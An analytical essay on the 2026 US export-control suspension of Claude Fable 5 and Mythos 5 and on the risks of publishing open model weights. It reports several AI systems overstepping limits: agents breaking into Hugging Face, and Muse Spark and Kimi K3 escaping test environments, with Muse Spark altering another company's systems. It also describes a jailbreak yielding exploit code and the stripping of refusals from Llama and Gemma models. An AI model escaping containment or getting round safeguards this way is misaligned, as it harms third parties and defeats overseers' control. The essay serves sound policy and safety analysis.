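On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

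At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Formally, the letter required a licence for such access, and Anthropic didn't have one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

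Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The Commerce Department may have wanted a complete shutdown. According to a journalist's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Dario Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company would have to withdraw the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post gives no source for the exchange.

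Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, in a letter that Bloomberg saw. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious was the security flaw?

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

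David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents this account alongside Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing new. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

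If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. Its statement on the day of the order had also left out the exploit code and mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Many outside security specialists supported the company. In an open letter of 14 June, known as the FreeFable letter, they asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120.

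The signers argued that attackers could get the same help from other models, so the order mainly hurt defenders. Stamos told Axios that example exploit code also shows security teams what they need to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn such examples into fully autonomous attacks.

His last point also helps explain the government's alarm. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, only safeguards kept the public from the ability Stamos described. An official who saw one safeguard fail within three days could reasonably wonder whether others would fail too. That was a good reason to test Fable 5 further, but a weaker one to cut off every foreign user before anyone had publicly shown that the jailbreak unlocked those more dangerous abilities.

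Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported no change to the weights, so customers apparently got the same model back with stricter screening.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

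Sending a file of weights abroad is plainly an export, but it is much less clear that Anthropic exports anything when someone in Paris sends a question to an American server and gets a reply.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, US law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Commerce relied on both deemed exports and exports abroad, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It used an "is informed" letter, through which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation.

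Harvard Law Review doubts that using a model amounts to a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, architecture or code. Commerce could argue that distillation turns access into a release, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its replies. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation doesn't seem enough to make a chat with Claude a release.

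Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory that some replies are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This could cover a reply containing working attack code, but not help with a tax return. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous replies, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

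In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the broader case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and an advanced model has both civilian and military uses, like many other things they cover. This is a good argument that the government should have such a power, but it doesn't show that existing rules grant it.

The government's earlier conduct suggests that existing export controls don't cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to such use. BIS had supported such a law, and had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The June letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence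 users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreigner.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Lutnick did not concede the point when he announced the withdrawal. He wrote, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of the two models, given the risks they "now" presented. Commerce could therefore issue a similar order again.

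### Published and unpublished weights

Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself, but the rules exempt published software. An American developer that sent a confidential copy of a model to an archive in London would be exporting it, and BIS could require a licence. If the developer published the same file online, it would probably not need one, so the law can make a confidential deposit harder than a public release.

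The Biden administration applied this distinction to AI in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the export control list and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but did not formally remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Even without that entry, BIS can send a company another letter.

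A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### American policy up to December 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the order's review as a voluntary 30-day check of a model's cyber abilities before release, and note that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Even so, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

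Officials finished a framework for these tests by 1 August but did not publish it, so reports of its contents rely on unnamed sources. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to people familiar with it cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The White House showed the framework mainly to big companies, so open-source developers largely had to guess at its terms, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

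The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Under the framework as reported, an American company could publish a model as capable as Mythos 5 without being asked to put it through the test. Officials may have thought no American open model was close to that level, or they may have cared more about helping American developers compete with Chinese ones. The exemption makes little difference to proposals to publish GPT-4o, whose hacking abilities are far below the state of the art.

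The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Participation was still voluntary in November, according to an unnamed official cited in a Bloomberg report that Shorouk News relayed in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. But executives told Ramkumar that skipping the tests would be risky, which is an understandable concern after the events of June.

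Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had also signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Chinese open-weight models are harder for the US government to control because export rules don't stop Americans from downloading files from abroad. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, officials discussed restricting such models and threatened sanctions over alleged distillation, which prompted the industry's July letter. Executive Order 13873, which concerns technology from foreign adversaries, might fit better than export rules, since Harvard Law Review points out that it was designed for imports. But US law limits the president's use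 of emergency economic powers against "informational materials", and opponents of a ban could argue that weights qualify. Sanctions on Moonshot could deter American companies from using K3, but they wouldn't remove copies already downloaded.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of published weights. Computing power is one such chokepoint. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. This rule could delay K3's successors, but it does not affect copies of K3 itself.

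China has reportedly considered limits of its own. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, people abroad could keep the versions they had already downloaded but would get no newer ones.

### Would a downloaded copy have helped?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the suspension as a warning about depending on hosted models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he wrote that businesses and governments were now seeking "reliable access to AI that no one else can terminate". He was wary of AI developers as well as governments, because Anthropic had at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for people doing research on language models.

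Others who drew this lesson had a commercial interest in it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and that the American software company Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models. Zhipu had promoted GLM-5.2 in much the same way. Their interest doesn't make the lesson wrong. However, Sakana's customers could still lose access to a hosted model if Sakana or the Japanese government withdrew it.

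A German company running a copy of Fable 5 on its own servers could have kept using it after this shutdown, because Anthropic could not have switched that copy off. The company might have needed a US licence to pass on the weights, since US rules also cover re-exports, but only if the weights were unpublished.

Anthropic had a strong reason not to offer such copies. Anyone with the weights could have run the model without the safeguards that run on the company's servers, and that model would have been much closer to Mythos 5.

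The realistic substitute was therefore an existing open model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2.7, which would have been good enough for routine programming, though perhaps not for the hardest work. But customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which stayed online throughout, and for many of them that was enough for a nineteen-day interruption. Holding a copy of a model's weights matters more if a government restricts every American host at once, or if someone's work depends on one model's exact behavior.

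Even then, a government has other ways to interfere.

| How a foreign user runs a model | Effect of an order like the one in June | What the US government could still restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Through an American developer's service | Access ends | Any later access |
| Published weights on a rented American server | The weights remain available | The server company's business with foreigners |
| Published weights on the user's own machines | None | New chips, later versions and downloads from American sites |

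Ng's argument is weakest on chips. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. A Malaysian university could lawfully download K3 but be unable to buy the machine needed to run it. If it already had the machine, the US government could do very little to stop it from running the model offline. Open weights therefore protect people from losing a model they can already run, but don't guarantee that they can replace the hardware or get a better model later.

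The suspension does little to support the case for retaining weights, because the order restricted access to the models without requiring Anthropic to delete anything. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 so quickly only because it had kept the weights, but no developer would delete its newest model after three days. A promise of continued access wouldn't have helped users either, since Anthropic would still have had to obey the order.

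The case matters more for where a developer or archive keeps its copies. Storing weights in several countries protects them against a local disaster or a hostile government, but sending unpublished weights abroad is the kind of transfer export law covers most clearly. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, and they could also stop an American archive from letting its foreign engineers handle the files. An archive that wants a second copy overseas should start with old models, because BIS would have much less reason to object to exporting Claude 1 than Mythos 5.

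## Whether published weights add to risk

An official deciding on an export licence and a developer answering a petition for open weights face the same question: how much harm would publication add? The answer is the model's marginal risk, the difference between the expected harm with publication and without it:

marginal risk = E[harm | published] − E[harm | not published]

The risk added by publishing a model's weights is the expected harm if they are published minus the expected harm if they are not. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The expected harm without publication is well above zero, because people already misuse other models and could do plenty of damage before any models existed. Much of the dispute over open weights is about what to count in that baseline.

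### Three baselines for one model

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to write software that steals company passwords, and 60 of them would succeed with a new model's help. The invented figures below show how many would succeed without the model, depending on what else they could use.

| What attackers could use instead | Successes without the new model | Successes that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
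| Textbooks and search engines | 20 | 40 |
| Closed models, when they get past the filters | 45 | 15 |
| The best open model already published | 55 | 5 |

The developer should compare its model with what attackers would use if the weights were not published. In this case they would use the existing open model, so publication adds five successes. The figure of 40 is an estimate of how much AI has helped attackers in total, which matters for other decisions. People who agree on all the facts can still quote either figure, depending on which comparison they are making.

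Small additions accumulate, though. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds five successful attacks a year, each can honestly call its own contribution small, but together they add 50. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

OpenAI faced this kind of choice before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. gpt-oss added very little compared with those two models, but it may have added a lot compared with a search engine,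 because the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

### Where the idea came from

In 2024, the debate over open models turned to marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from computer security to assess it. An analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst next presents the evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easy the new risk is to defend against, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

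Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left some of this out. They said those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but stressed that the studies weren't necessarily wrong.

They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Someone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's photographs and share the new model, and others can then make such images on a laptop without the skill that Photoshop requires.

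Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. This is a reason to examine the first result closely, but the second result goes against their employers' interests.

In a report that President Biden had ordered, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, exceeded the risk from other technology, and came from models whose weights were not yet public. The agency admitted that current evidence could hardly establish all three. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them.

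### How publication could raise the risk

Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. How much this matters depends on how much misuse the developer would have caught. Anthropic closed the accounts of the studio behind thousands of false dating personas, but by then Claude had complied in most of the conversations. Kapoor and colleagues point out a similar difficulty in computer security, where a request to find flaws in a program may come from a thief or from the program's owner, and the company hosting the model has to guess which.

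Some monitoring can also continue after weights are published. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so many people will use them through a commercial host that could watch for abuse. A determined attacker can avoid those hosts by renting or buying machines, but that costs money and takes some skill.

A more serious problem is that the developer cannot recall published weights. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, and an attacker would have no reason to.

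Recall is most valuable for the first model with a given ability. Withdrawing the only model that can plan a certain attack would stop people from using it, but if twenty other models could do the same, attackers would switch to one of those.

Publishing weights also lets one skilled person remove a model's refusals and upload the altered copy for thousands of people who couldn't have done it themselves. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but showing marginal risk would also require checking whether the answer was correct and whether it would have helped a reader more than published virology papers do.

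### How publication could lower the risk

Outsiders can examine a published model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a team whose work partly depends on having the weights. Independent researchers may find a fault that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

But finding a fault in a published model doesn't repair the copies already in use. The benefit is mostly to developers of later models, who can avoid the same mistake. It also depends on people studying the model, and few will study an obscure one for free. A developer could get much of the same scrutiny by giving the weights to selected researchers under supervision, an arrangement NTIA also describes. The case for publication is stronger if the developer would choose only friendly researchers.

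Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2 after commercial closed models refused to help. This is good evidence that an open model can reduce harm in an emergency, although it is a single case. A victim can also run an open model on its own machines to examine confidential logs without sending them to another company.

Open weights might also protect society from a single point of failure. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on one AI model to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors that exposed a huge number of computers at once. If companies customise open models in different ways, one attack is less likely to work on all of them.

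Open weights protect better against a shutdown, such as that of Claude Fable 5 in June, than against a flaw that every copy shares. Thousands of companies may fine-tune the same open model and all inherit its flaws, and no central host can then fix those flaws for everyone.

### Attack and defence in cyber and biology

Attackers and defenders can download the same model, so the effect of publication depends partly on who gets more out of it.

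In computer security, a defender has to worry about every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired. But a software company has the source code, can search it for flaws before selling the program, and can send a repair to every customer. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which a language model extended the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a tool that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers as long as defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

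Many organisations won't invest in defence. A small hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated in years, and publishing a model's weights gives attackers better tools without making the hospital safer. Publication could therefore help defenders more than attackers at a large software company, but help attackers more at the hospital.

Defenses against a disease can't be distributed like a software update. A model might help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, while an infectious disease spreads by itself. A model that speeds up design equally for attackers and defenders could therefore help attackers more.

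The size of the possible harm also matters. If publishing a model's weights added a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that killed a million people, it would add ten expected deaths. A developer could run many tests without detecting such a small increase in probability.

The attacker also has to do slow physical work, such as obtaining materials, keeping cells alive and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, which helps the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that lack of information may not be the main obstacle, and that governments may do more good by intervening later in the process. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is ordering.

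The July letter's case for arming defenders is therefore more convincing for computer security, and Dario Amodei's worry about attackers for disease.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models lag well behind closed ones, publishing a frontier model's weights would give attackers a more capable model than they could otherwise download. If the lag is only a few months, publication would mainly give them that capability a few months sooner.

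AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security knowledge to problems that usually require ten years' experience. They also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, ten times each. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

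| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimated from these results that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a non-frontier model seven months older. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

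AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before open models catch up. Suppose half the machines still exposed to a flaw get the repair every two months. A quarter would still be exposed after four months, and about 9% after seven. The three extra months would make a real difference to defenders, provided they have access to the closed model and use it.

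The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the tests probably overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company. But AISI didn't tune the open models for best performance, as a serious attacker might. It also hadn't yet tested Kimi K3. In a later joint test with its American counterpart, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The latest closed models may therefore have widened the gap again.

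The research organisation Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability by an average of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. When Epoch applied a stricter rule, requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

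The true gap may be larger still, because companies keep some of their best closed models to themselves and Epoch can't include them. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train too closely for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside hosts may run open models badly, making the models look worse in private tests than they are.

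Epoch earlier estimated a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025, so the overall gap grew slightly while AISI's cyber gap shrank. The two estimates cover different abilities and periods, so neither trend reliably predicts the other.

The time open models take to catch up with a closed model can be used to roughly estimate the marginal risk of publishing its weights. If the closed model would enable 30 more successful attacks a year than the best open one, and open models will catch up in four months, publishing its weights today would add 30 × 4/12, or ten, attacks. This method works for harms that happen at a steady rate, such as fraud, but poorly for pandemics, because one release of a virus during those four months could do nearly all the damage.

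A retired model is usually less capable than the open models already available. On Epoch's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 points and the open model Kimi K2.6 scores about 152.

AISI and Epoch measured what models can do, not how many attacks occur. Estimating harm from these figures would require knowing how many attackers are held back only by the lack of a better model, and how many of those can't already get the same help from a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats the added risk of open models, compared with closed ones, as unresolved.

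### The laboratory trial

The evidence about people is better in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of such work, and randomly gave 76 of them internet access without AI and 77 internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

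The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their main challenge was to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
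|---|---|---|
| Completed all three parts | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Kept the cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second is suggestive, and it was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before giving up. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

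The trial does not rule out that AI helps. So few people finished in either group that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The participants were beginners, so the trial did not test whether AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

These results contrast with those of written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on laboratory troubleshooting. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences.

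The trial measured what AI adds to ordinary internet sources, and it did not test open weights because every model in it was closed. But the companies' safety classifiers were off, so participants had something closer to an unmonitored open model than to a normal commercial service. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 is now about level with GPT-5, the highest-scoring model that participants used. Open models can therefore probably give a beginner similar help today, though a general index is only a rough guide to ability in biology. The modest effect found in the trial may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026.

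### Harm from closed models

OpenAI's own agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, so no outsider needed the weights of OpenAI's unreleased model. MacCarthy adds that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, got onto the internet during a security test because an outside testing company had set it up wrongly. The model altered another company's internal systems.

These incidents show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't make it safe, but they don't show that publication would have been safer. The attack on Hugging Face would have happened whether or not OpenAI later published the weights, so it doesn't count toward the risk added by publication. Publication would have let other people run the same model, and OpenAI couldn't have deactivated their copies.

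MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped from its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Thousands of people can now run K3 with whatever precautions they choose, and an accident on one of their machines may never become public.

### Does restriction only move the risk?

Some defenders of open weights argue that restricting them could increase the risk. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects people who lose legal access to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, where nobody can supervise them. He would rather let weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them. He also worries that restrictions would make poorer countries, which often can't train a leading model, more dependent on foreign companies.

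Gomes supports this with evidence about other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around bans, but neither involves a ban on weights or shows that total harm rose.

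For a restriction to backfire, the people who evade it must become more dangerous by enough to outweigh those it stops. If a share s of misusers give up, and each of the others does k times as much harm as before, harm rises only if

(1 − s) × k > 1

If 60% gave up, the remaining 40% would each have to do more than 2.5 times as much harm for total harm to rise. That is hard to believe of people who already run models on their own machines, since nobody was supervising them before. It is more plausible for people who now use open models through a reputable cloud host and would move to one that ignores abuse. Gomes himself expects less displacement where governments offer a supervised alternative.

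MacCarthy opposes a general ban too, but wants open models to face the same safety tests as closed ones. He objects to the exemption for open models in the government's secret testing framework. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should make the tests of version 1.2 less rigorous.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model with its safeguards removed to see what an attacker would have, and can still decide not to publish. This answers the common objection that tests are pointless if anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy's reply to that objection, that people can get round the safeguards of closed models as well, is weaker.

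Open and closed models should have different pass marks even if they take the same tests, because only a closed model can rely on its host's filters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for a different margin of safety for open models, but notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to them. Until someone does, a regulator could run every test MacCarthy wants and still not know which results should stop a release.

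Enforcement is difficult but not hopeless. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a model that failed could be enforced against Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and compares it to gun bans, which reduce the number of guns without eliminating them. The comparison is imperfect because model weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free. It works better for a model of K3's size, which few people can run at home, than for one that fits on a laptop.

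The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts open models less than a year behind closed ones and treats their release as irreversible. It describes the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report drew on more than 100 experts and recommends no particular policy.

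Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer that doesn't know what a new model can do has a reason to wait. But waiting hurts defenders if they need the model in the meantime. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for a model with a new and poorly understood ability in biology, and weak for one that only matches what people can already download.

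## Whether safeguards survive publication

The classifier that Anthropic added when it restored Claude Fable 5 runs on the company's servers, so anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it. The safety of a published model therefore depends on the safeguards inside the weights and how hard they are to remove.

### Safeguards around the model and inside it

The host runs some safeguards, such as filters, abuse monitoring, account bans and the switching that moved sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to another model. These are not part of the weights, so publication removes them all. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, as Alibaba and IBM have done, and a responsible host may use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that users can trivially disable such a filter.

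Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and every downloaded copy includes this safeguard. But the training mostly changes a model's responses rather than the information in its weights. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still contain the explanation, and later training can make the model provide it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that adapted an open model to its own records might therefore make it less safe without noticing. The same can happen to closed models when a company sells fine-tuning as a service, but the company can inspect the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

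### The tests of May 2026

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models whose protections had been removed. The Irish Times reprinted the Financial Times report of 25 May as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of the poison ricin, which the original would not discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card information, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

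Like CivAI's poliovirus demonstration, these tests show that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers would help someone carry out an attack. This caveat doesn't apply to the abuse stories, because a model doesn't need accurate information to write them.

The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person can download many models. Still, most people who want an altered model can evidently download one without knowing how to make it.

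Google replied that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its models before release. In August, researchers from the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

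If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker can't uncover it just by removing refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for a list of technical terms and approved more than nine in ten documents. A small classifier then read the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list caught, about 8% of the main training text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

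The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for chance, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

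O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through up to 10,000 training steps (each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific writing. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

The attack still took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $40 to $130 at the rental prices used earlier for Claude Opus 3. The researchers suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The harmless documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

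An attacker can also get around filtering without training the model further. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. But a person who already has the right scientific paper needs less help from a model.

Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting a model's knowledge than its behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic, perhaps because abuse doesn't depend on rare facts. Filtering would probably have done little, therefore, to prevent the altered Gemma 3's stories.

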